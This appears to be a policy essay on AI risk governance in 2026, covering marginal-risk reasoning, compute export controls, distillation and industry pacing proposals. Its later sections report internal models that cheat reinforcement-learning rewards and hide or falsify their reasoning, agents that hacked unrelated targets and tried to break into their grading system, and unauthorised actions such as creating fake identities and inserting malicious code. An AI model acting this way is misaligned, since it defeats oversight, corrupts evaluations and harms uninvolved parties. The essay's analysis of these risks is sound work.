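Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The most thorough objections come from Williams and colleagues, who doubt that a company can establish the facts it needs: that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that loosening its own would add little to the total risk. The frameworks don't explain how companies would establish them.

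A company would have to judge whether a competitor's model had crossed a threshold without seeing the competitor's private data, and companies have trouble judging even their own models. Anthropic released Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not tell whether the model needed them. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's private data, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

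Public reports are a poor substitute. A company that believed the June headlines about GLM-5.2 might have loosened its own safeguards in response to a model well below the level it feared.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret and a model's answers reveal only part of what protects it. A company under commercial pressure also has an incentive to underestimate its rivals' safeguards. These problems are smaller when the rival's model is open-weight, because its owner can't control how people run it and anyone can test it, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

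A rule based only on whether a rival has crossed the same threshold can mislead. Mythos 5 and GLM-5.3 may both be above a given threshold, but Mythos 5 is much better at building exploits. If Anthropic removed the hacking filters from Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5, attackers would gain a good deal of hacking ability that GLM-5.3 can't give them. The existence of GLM-5.3 could at most justify weaker safeguards on a Claude model of about the same strength.

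### Harms that a rival's model does not replace

The calculation in which 90% of attackers switch assumes they know about the other model and can use it easily. Williams and colleagues question both assumptions. A criminal may know only the most famous chatbot, or may lack the skill and hardware to run an open-weight model. If only 30% switch, the famous chatbot's safeguards still prevent 70% of the harm.

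Attackers can also combine models. One may be better at finding a flaw and another at writing the code that exploits it, so two models with weak safeguards can do more damage together than either could alone. The second model then adds risk even if it's no better overall than the first.

Many accidental harms depend mainly on how many people use a model. If bad medical advice or encouragement of a delusion seriously harms one user in a million, a company with 100 million users harms about 100 people. A rival that harms another 100 does not lower that number. If the company drops its safeguards because the rival has none, it exposes its own users to a danger they did not face before.

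These clauses make the least sense for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people can't stop it. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one, but each uncontrolled system adds a separate chance of disaster. Williams and colleagues point out that if one system has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second like it could double the total risk. Several escaped systems might also exchange code or strategies and become harder to contain.

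### Two baselines and ten models

Whether a model looks dangerous depends on the baseline against which its marginal risk is measured. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) describes two. The pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. The post-AI baseline is a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers do not consistently state which one they use.

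The difference grows with each release. If ten models appear one after another and each raises the existing risk by 10%, the risk ends up at 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its starting level.

| Model | Rise over the previous risk (post-AI) | Rise over the starting risk (pre-AI) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 21% |
| Fourth | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 10% | 159% |

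A regulator that allowed any model adding no more than 10% to existing risk would approve all ten models. If it instead capped total risk at 50% above the starting level, it would stop the fifth. Each model also adds more risk in absolute terms than the last. If the starting risk were 1% a year, the first model would add 0.10 percentage points and the tenth would add 0.24. Identical systems that fail independently would each add slightly less than the one before, so the example fits best when each new model is more capable or less guarded than the last.

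Developers could pass the 10% test by taking smaller steps. A model that raises the risk by 21% fails, but a company that releases a halfway version first can pass twice. Small increases from many developers also add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, it rises by more than 10% a month and more than triples in a year, though each company's increases look minor.

This kind of erosion is hard to notice if nobody has written down how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation.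 Violations are harder to prove when a company has reserved the right to adjust to its rivals.

### The careless laboratory

Some critics reject marginal risk as a way to decide whether a dangerous project is acceptable. They compare AI developers to laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. If a laboratory's poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, its managers can't excuse themselves by pointing to another laboratory that is just as bad. In most of life, "everyone else is doing it" doesn't excuse putting other people's lives at risk. The excuse also makes cooperation harder, because it normalises the behaviour that everyone should be agreeing to stop.

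The comparison is good, but it doesn't count against correctly calculated marginal risk. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic, and two have a 21.4% chance. The second adds ten percentage points, almost as much as the first, so its marginal risk is plainly unacceptable.

Biologists sometimes accept a narrower form of the argument. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already study a virus, people may consider the risk from one more fairly low, and they are more likely to object to work on a new pathogen. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, and AI developers mostly don't. It's also hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut maintenance because a competitor has had more crashes.

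Critics add that there are only about three to ten leading developers, so each one's share of the total risk can't be tiny. If AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction, a developer responsible for a tenth of that risk would still account for a 1% chance of extinction.

The best reply is that developers don't always add equal amounts of risk. If each developer has an 80% chance of building superintelligence and a 10% chance of making it safe, and the first to build it determines the outcome, the chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third adds less than three percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Shared flaws can also reduce the risk that later developers add.

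This reply shows that a late entrant's marginal risk can be small, but it hardly shows that the situation is acceptable. The calculation also treats the other developers' plans as fixed, but a new entrant may make them hurry or make an agreement harder to reach. If the risk from even one project were 72%, its owners would also have a selfish reason to stop, and they would mainly need confidence that the others would stop too.

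Defenders of the leading companies also argue that these companies don't justify their work by marginal risk alone. The companies believe that their presence improves the odds of a good outcome, for example through safety research. This is a claimed benefit to be weighed against the risk, and Anthropic requires itself to set out such benefits when it relies on a marginal risk analysis. Outsiders will find them even harder to check than a rival's safeguards, since almost any company can believe that the world is better off with it in the lead.

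### Who is choosing

A post-AI baseline is right for a company deciding about one model when the other models will exist whatever it does, the danger is misuse, and the attackers it worries about can already use something at least as good. Reflection AI's decision to publish Beam meets these conditions fairly well, because Kimi K3's weights were public and nobody could withdraw them. A company that drops safeguards because of a rival's closed model has a weaker case, since the rival may restore its safeguards next month and other companies may respond by dropping theirs too.

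A regulator with authority over all the companies can still influence their decisions about models. If it judges each model only against the ones it has already approved, every approval makes the next one easier to justify. It therefore needs to measure the total added risk from a fixed, pre-AI baseline and set a limit on that total.

American officials can't withdraw GLM-5.3, though, so they would be wrong to credit a block on an American model with preventing harm that GLM-5.3 makes possible anyway. They need a post-AI baseline to work out what blocking the American model would achieve, and a pre-AI baseline to tell whether the total harm has become intolerable.

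When the total exceeds the limit, the newest model isn't necessarily the one to block. In the example, the fifth model breaks the 50% limit, but it raises the risk by the same proportion as each of the others. Blocking it alone would favor the four companies that had already used most of the allowance, and would leave the risk 46% above where it started. Requiring better safeguards from all five companies might reduce the risk further and keep more of the benefits.

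## Keeping a capability scarce while its cost falls

A limit on total risk gets harder to enforce every year, even if the first developers obey it. The first company to build a dangerous capability usually pays the most for it. Later developers can copy the capability for less because they have faster chips and better methods, and they know from the start that it's possible. Sytsma (2026) models this problem for RAND in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. Counterproliferation here means keeping a dangerous capability away from actors a government doesn't trust with it.

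### From falling costs to failed enforcement

In Sytsma's model, an actor such as a state, a company or a criminal group compares the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, actors who used to find the capability too expensive begin to want it. The authorities will tolerate a fixed number of owners and have to stop the rest, so as demand grows they have more actors to watch. This may eventually cost more than they can keep paying, so controls can weaken without any change of policy.

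Sytsma finds that failure requires several conditions at once, and that policy can influence most of them. An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Sytsma's model, shows how enforcement can run out of money. Suppose that copying a capability costs $100 million when it first appears, and that the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year. Each fall triples the number of actors who would pay for it, and watching one actor costs $1 million a year.

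| Years after the first system | Cost of copying it | Actors who would pay | Yearly cost of watching them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | $10 million |
| 1 | $33 million | 30 | $30 million |
| 2 | $11 million | 90 | $90 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 270 | $270 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 810 | $810 million |

A budget of $500 million a year is enough for about three and a half years, and doubling it adds less than eight months. Cheaper methods of enforcement help much more. If four times as many actors cost only twice as much to watch, the original budget would be enough for about seven years. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Checking customers through a few chip makers and cloud companies probably fits that description better than inspecting every customer's premises.

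Few people would use some dangerous capabilities even if they were cheap. Far more people want to steal money than to start an epidemic, so a cheap hacking tool might attract thousands of users and an equally cheap biological tool only a handful. That makes biological capabilities easier to police, although each failure could be much worse.

### How much time a control buys

Most controls work by making a capability more expensive to copy. If a control multiplies the cost by k, and the cost falls by a factor of f every year, then:

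delay in years = ln k / ln f

If a capability costs C today and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, it will cost C/fᵗ after t years. A control that multiplies the cost by k raises this to kC/fᵗ. The control therefore delays followers by the number of years it takes for fᵗ to equal k. For example, if the cost falls threefold a year, a control that raises it tenfold delays followers by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

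A threefold fall in cost each year is a reasonable guess. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, not counting cheaper chips.

| The control raises the cost | Cost falls twofold a year | Threefold | Fivefold |
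|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1 year | 8 months | 5 months |
| Tenfold | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| A hundredfold | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |

Long delays are very hard to achieve by raising the cost of a capability. In biology, where defences might take five years to develop, a control would have to raise the cost 243-fold to cover that period.

The formula applies only to actors held back by price. Sytsma likewise argues that such controls affect actors close to the margin of acquiring the capability. A military ready to spend $2 billion would get the capability in the first year whether copying it cost $100 million or $1 billion. A criminal group ready to spend $10 million would wait 4.2 years at the higher cost instead of 2.1.

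However, the criminal group may never have to train a model, because it can get the capability as soon as somebody who can afford to copy it publishes the weights. Chip controls therefore protect the public from small criminals mainly by delaying the first developer who would publish. At present that developer is probably Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

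A control can also make the cost fall faster. The London think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that DeepSeek, although it lacked the best chips, produced a strong, cheap model through better memory management and artificial training data. Suppose a control raises costs tenfold, but the shortage pushes engineers to cut costs fourfold a year instead of threefold. The control would then delay a follower willing to pay a tenth of the original cost by 1.2 years instead of 2.1, and after eight years the capability would be cheaper than without the control. Lawfare suspects that American efforts at denial have had some of this effect by pushing China to build its own cheaper AI and give it away. It's hard to tell how much, because even developers with plenty of chips save money by training more efficiently.

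### Why the largest investors stay ahead

Falling costs help the leaders as well as the followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency lets more actors afford any given level of performance and also gives each actor better performance for the money it already spends. If efficiency triples, a developer with $10 million can reach an existing capability that used to take $30 million, while one with $1 billion can reach a new capability that would have taken $3 billion.

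New dangers should therefore usually appear first at a few companies that spend heavily. If those companies test for a dangerous capability and report what they find, governments can learn about it before it spreads. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers need to share this information, and that governments should either prepare for the capability to become common or intervene in its spread.

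It is less clear whether the leader's newer model protects anyone against the follower's model, because people still have to install the software fixes the newer model suggests and wait for the vaccines it helps design.

### Nonproliferation and adaptation

Nonproliferation would limit who can get a dangerous capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes three measures to keep terrorists and other unpredictable actors from getting the means to kill many people. Governments would track AI chips so that only legitimate users get them, companies would protect model weights and sensitive research from theft, and developers would build safeguards into the models people are allowed to use. Great powers that distrust each other could still agree on this, as they did on keeping the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear bombs away from terrorists.

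The argument is strongest when a single attack would be catastrophic and no defence is ready. If even one group in a thousand would use a capability to start a pandemic, giving it to a million people is intolerable, however useful it is to the rest. The programme also combines controls on chips and weights with safeguards, so it doesn't have to fail when one of them does.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of this account of the danger but rejects the remedy. A government may want to watch whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and those always need enormous computing clusters. But preventing misuse means stopping people from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner thinks a task that needs a world-class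 cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A permanent ban would then require authorities to monitor ordinary people's computers, and it would still fail.

Toner's alternative is to treat the time before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, or preparation window. Developers first find out what the newest models can do. Governments and companies then use the months or years before similar models become common to build defences, many of which have nothing to do with AI. Defences against hacking include training the people who run power and water systems and planning for recovery after a large attack. Defences against biological threats include screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Toner would lengthen the buffer with limited delays to the release of open models and earlier forecasts of coming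 capabilities.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that nonproliferation concentrates power and leaves society fragile, since safety then depends on the controls never failing. They also doubt that safeguards inside a model can provide most of the protection, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing. An email filter can check the sender and the link, so they would put more of the protection there.

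Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail because the buffer is too short or the defences are too hard to build, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also leaves loss of control out of the argument, because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. She thinks chip controls are much more realistic for limiting who can build the most advanced systems.

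These concessions narrow the dispute considerably. Toner reports that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, and she wants that too. She still disagrees with those who would keep a capability scarce indefinitely, as she reads Hendrycks and colleagues to want. The delay calculation supports Toner on that point, because each extra year of delay requires another threefold increase in cost.

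Sytsma would use the time to secure whatever else an attacker needs besides the model, since those inputs may stay scarce after the model is widely available. This suits biology well, because an attacker has to buy DNA and run a laboratory, but it suits hacking less well. A ransomware gang needs a victim with unpatched software and a way to collect the money. Both are common, though police and banks can make the money harder to collect. An AI system acting on its own against people's wishes would need computing power, but it might not need anything else that a government could withhold.

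### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of nonproliferation can cite the limited spread of nuclear weapons as a success. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Nine nuclear states can form 36 pairs of possible enemies, while 25 could form 300. Many of those pairs would never fight, but more pairs would have meant more chances for a crisis to escalate.

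Controls on material were only one reason nuclear weapons stayed rare. The United States promised to protect allies such as West Germany and Japan, and states that joined the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 received help with civilian nuclear power. The rarity of nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence that controls alone can keep something rare.

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz doubted that keeping nuclear weapons rare was worth so much. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that the weapons make their owners careful by making it obvious how destructive a war would be, and that new owners would be no exception. He preferred gradual spread to either no spread or rapid spread. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that the military organisations that run these weapons have accidents, hide mistakes and follow bad routines, so each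 new nuclear state would add its own chance of an unintended disaster.

Waltz's argument doesn't easily apply to a freely available hacking model. Deterrence works on states because they have cities to lose and everyone can usually tell where a missile came from. A criminal with a downloaded model may be impossible to identify. The argument might apply to a few governments with equally strong AI, if each could trace an attack. Sagan's reply applies better, because a careless developer can cause harm without intending to.

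The physical comparison has a different weakness, which is that a bomb needs material that is hard to make, even with better technology. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, and weapon-makers usually want uranium that is around 90% uranium-235. Separating it takes a large industrial plant, and a state that explodes a bomb has to make new material for the next one. Gas centrifuges made separation easier because they are cheaper to run than the older plants, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a simple bomb still takes kilograms of material, about as much as it did decades ago.

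The amount of material needed to reach a given AI capability falls every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a small bomb also kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A trained model is even harder to contain than uranium, because people can copy it without using anything up.

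*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) identifies several more ways the incentives around AI differ from those around nuclear weapons. It finds that the same AI chips and methods serve civilian and military purposes, so a government can hardly restrict one without the other. It adds that leading in AI brings prestige, whereas building a nuclear weapon can bring stigma, and that the number of actors who matter grows over time because copying an existing capability is much easier than reaching a new one. Lawfare notes that hundreds of millions of people depend on models already on sale. Restricting those models would interrupt people's work, unlike locking up enriched uranium.

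The nuclear comparison works best for chips, because they are physical objects and training the most advanced models takes large numbers of them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors could adapt their methods of accounting for nuclear material, at a cost below or roughly similar to what states already accepted. The estimate assumes that rules cover only very large training runs in data centres, and that people can't use ordinary chips to get around them. As the cost of any given capability falls, this assumption becomes weaker.

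### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got around part of the restriction by renting American chips in other countries, which they could use over the internet to train models. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls issued a rule to close this route, and it took effect on 19 November (BIS, 2026).

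The rule works through chip sales. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence for advanced chips, although the rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters.

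"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance, in one data centre or several working as one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts this at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That's tiny compared with the clusters that train the most advanced models, but not compared with those of two years ago. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on similar chips. A cluster of 750 such chips could do that in about five months.

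The rule can slow the next flagship model while leaving older capabilities within reach. If a capability needs 20,000 such chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year, it will drop below the threshold in about three years. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would apply to more and more ordinary businesses.

Early reports suggest that the restrictions affect Chinese developers. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) expect the time between Moonshot's major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing power. According to The News International, Moonshot also cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

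Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases doesn't necessarily double its lag behind American companies. If each new model is as far behind on its release day as before, the longer wait between models adds only about three months to the average lag. If each release brings the same improvement as before but takes twice as long, Moonshot falls another six months behind each year. The reported figure fits either case, and the difference matters a great deal to defenders.

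Z.ai's experience suggests that a follower can partly offset chip restrictions by designing more efficient models. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but The Business Times reports that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right and training costs are proportional to size, the new design cuts the cost of training a model this capable by a factor of roughly 2.7 to 4. When costs fall threefold a year, the delay formula implies that a cut of this size shortens the delay from a control by about a year.

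### Training on a rival's answers

Z.ai's delay began before the November rule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. In distillation, a developer puts questions to one model and trains another on its answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how a developer can have a stronger model write training examples, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean data, or grade the weaker model's work. The developer gains some of the stronger model's skill without stealing its weights, and needs less computing power because much of the computation runs on the rival's computers.

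Distillation therefore weakens chip controls. If a chip shortage makes one route ten times as expensive but distillation costs only three times the original amount, followers will use distillation, and the delay will be one year instead of 2.1. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese documents, finds that Chinese organisations are using American models in increasingly sophisticated ways as chip restrictions tighten.

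Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, according to CNAS. One network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September, Anthropic disclosed almost 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International. The increase may come partly from better detection.

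It is difficult to measure how much distillation helps. CNAS explains that a proper experiment would train the same large model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. CNAS infers that distillation must be worthwhile because companies in a fiercely competitive market keep paying for it. That inference is reasonable, but it gives little indication of how large the benefit is.

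The best available figure comes from DeepSeek's own researchers. The News International reports that they expected their lag of three to six months behind the leading American models to grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. Stopping distillation would therefore add three to six months of delay. If costs fall threefold a year, the delay formula equates this to raising the follower's costs by about 30% to 70%. The estimate is private and reported second-hand, but it suggests that distillation is helpful to DeepSeek and far from essential.

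Training on American models' answers may matter even less for the most dangerous skills. Fable 5's filters make it hard for a rival to collect the model's answers to hacking requests, and Z.ai says GLM-5.3 learned to find vulnerabilities through practice. A developer with a good general model and enough chips could teach its model other skills the same way, without any American answers.

Stopping distillation also has drawbacks for ordinary customers. Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, so users have a harder time seeing how a model reached an answer. Cloud companies that sell access to the models promise not to pass customers' questions and answers to the developers. CNAS notes that this promise can make distillation harder to detect, but a hospital or a law firm may depend on it. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes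 a joint letter in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies asked governments to distinguish distillation from unlawful copying, because every major developer uses the technique.

### What export controls can't reach

Distillation shows how hard it is to control something people can send over the internet. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, recounts that export controls on software and data have done far worse than those on physical goods. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only until a model's weights are published. An export rule therefore has to act earlier, at points such as the supply of chips.

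American law moved in this direction in November, when the rule on remote access formally removed an export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. The government had used export powers against two closed models in June, but its standing rules now concentrate on chips.

How much the delay from these controls helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Between 22 May and 2 November, open-source maintainers patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 100 a month. About 4,500 reports were still open, although many may not describe real flaws. At that pace, delaying the next open-weight model by four months would give maintainers time to patch about 400 more flaws, and clearing the backlog would take nearly four years.

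Paying for twice as many repairs a month would fix as many flaws as doubling the delay, and it would be easier. A government whose control raises costs tenfold would have to raise them a hundredfold to double the delay.

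## Leaving the strongest models to a few companies

Controls on chips and distillation slow the companies that are behind and leave the strongest AI with those that already have it. By the autumn of 2026, many people at the leading companies doubted that their newest models were safe enough to release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that there were two main responses to these concerns. Some people wanted to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the company, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

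Part of the worry is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and gets a reward when a test scores it well. A model can also raise its score by cheating, and more capable models are better at cheating. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version.

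### What the autumn proposals would stop

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry two days before that report. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text. They would promise not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor their models much better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, explains that they would also agree on ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

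According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, and perplexity is e raised to that average. With natural logarithms, the two losses are perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. On average, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model among 2.1.

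Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan similarly replied to Pachocki that GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of capability. Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Pachocki's limits would include "other measurements", so this objection depends on what those are.

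Each company also measures its loss on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable. An outside evaluator could fix much of this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because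 models are now capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November sequel, sets out principles for an American law, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

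Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each model and can't start the next until the latest one is ready to use in the work. A 14-day wait would slow the company by about 13%, a 60-day wait by 40% and a 90-day wait by half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would have to comply | What the leaders would keep |
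|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Public release of the strongest models | Any company that chooses it | Full use of their own models |
| No new training | Further models | Any company that chooses it | The models they have |
| Pachocki's common limits | Progress past an agreed point | Every developer that signs | Everything up to that point |
| Amodei's law | Unchecked use of new models to build better ones | Leading companies in the United States | Continued training, at a slower pace |

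Pachocki's limits would reduce the leaders' advantage more than keeping models for internal use would. If a company six months ahead stops at a common limit, a follower improving at the same pace will reach the limit six months later and the lead will be gone. If the leader instead keeps its model for internal use, it continues to improve, and rivals can't train on the model's answers because they can't buy access to it. Amodei wants to slow down without letting China catch up, so he combines pacing with continued export controls.

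### Models that stay inside the company

Internal use would prevent most misuse by outsiders, and Anterola and colleagues estimate that the remaining cyber harm would be close to zero. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the estimate doesn't include what the model might do by itself.

Unreleased models have already caused some of the worst incidents. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents hacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and they tried to break into the system grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

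Other companies had milder versions of the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and put malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic paused some of its training and cyber tests after incidents of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

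An internal model can also affect the next model more than a public one does. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company called it an exploratory version and had no plan to release it. A hidden flaw in such a model could pass to the next one through the code and data it produced, and no customer would have had a chance to notice. Someone could also steal the weights, which would end the restriction at once. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment.

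Restricting a model to internal use therefore makes sense when the main danger is misuse by customers, but it does little about the danger that worries many of the employees, which is that nobody can control the model. It also gives up most of the public benefit. A company could recover some of that benefit by selling narrow products built on the model, for instance in science or mathematics, without giving customers the model itself.

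Stopping training would address the employees' worry more directly, but only at the company that stopped. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic, second-hand, as arguing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". A halt mandatory for every company would avoid this, but someone would have to enforce it.

### Whether fewer rivals take more care

Keeping followers out may make the leaders more careful, because a company with fewer rivals has less need to rush. *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) presents the best-known model of this idea. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team that takes more care is more likely to lose. The winner avoids disaster with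 probability s.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that adds a little safety benefits only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The extra safety also lowers its chance of winning, at a cost of es/μ. Teams add safety until the two are equal:

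1/n = es/μ, so s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each has less reason to make sure its own victory would be safe, because it will probably not win. Safety also falls when the teams are more hostile to each other, or when skill matters less for winning than cutting corners does.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), again up to 1. If everyone knows everything, the leader takes just enough care to stay ahead, so s is its lead over the second team divided by e. Solving the model for μ = 2 and e = 1 gives these chances of disaster:

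| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

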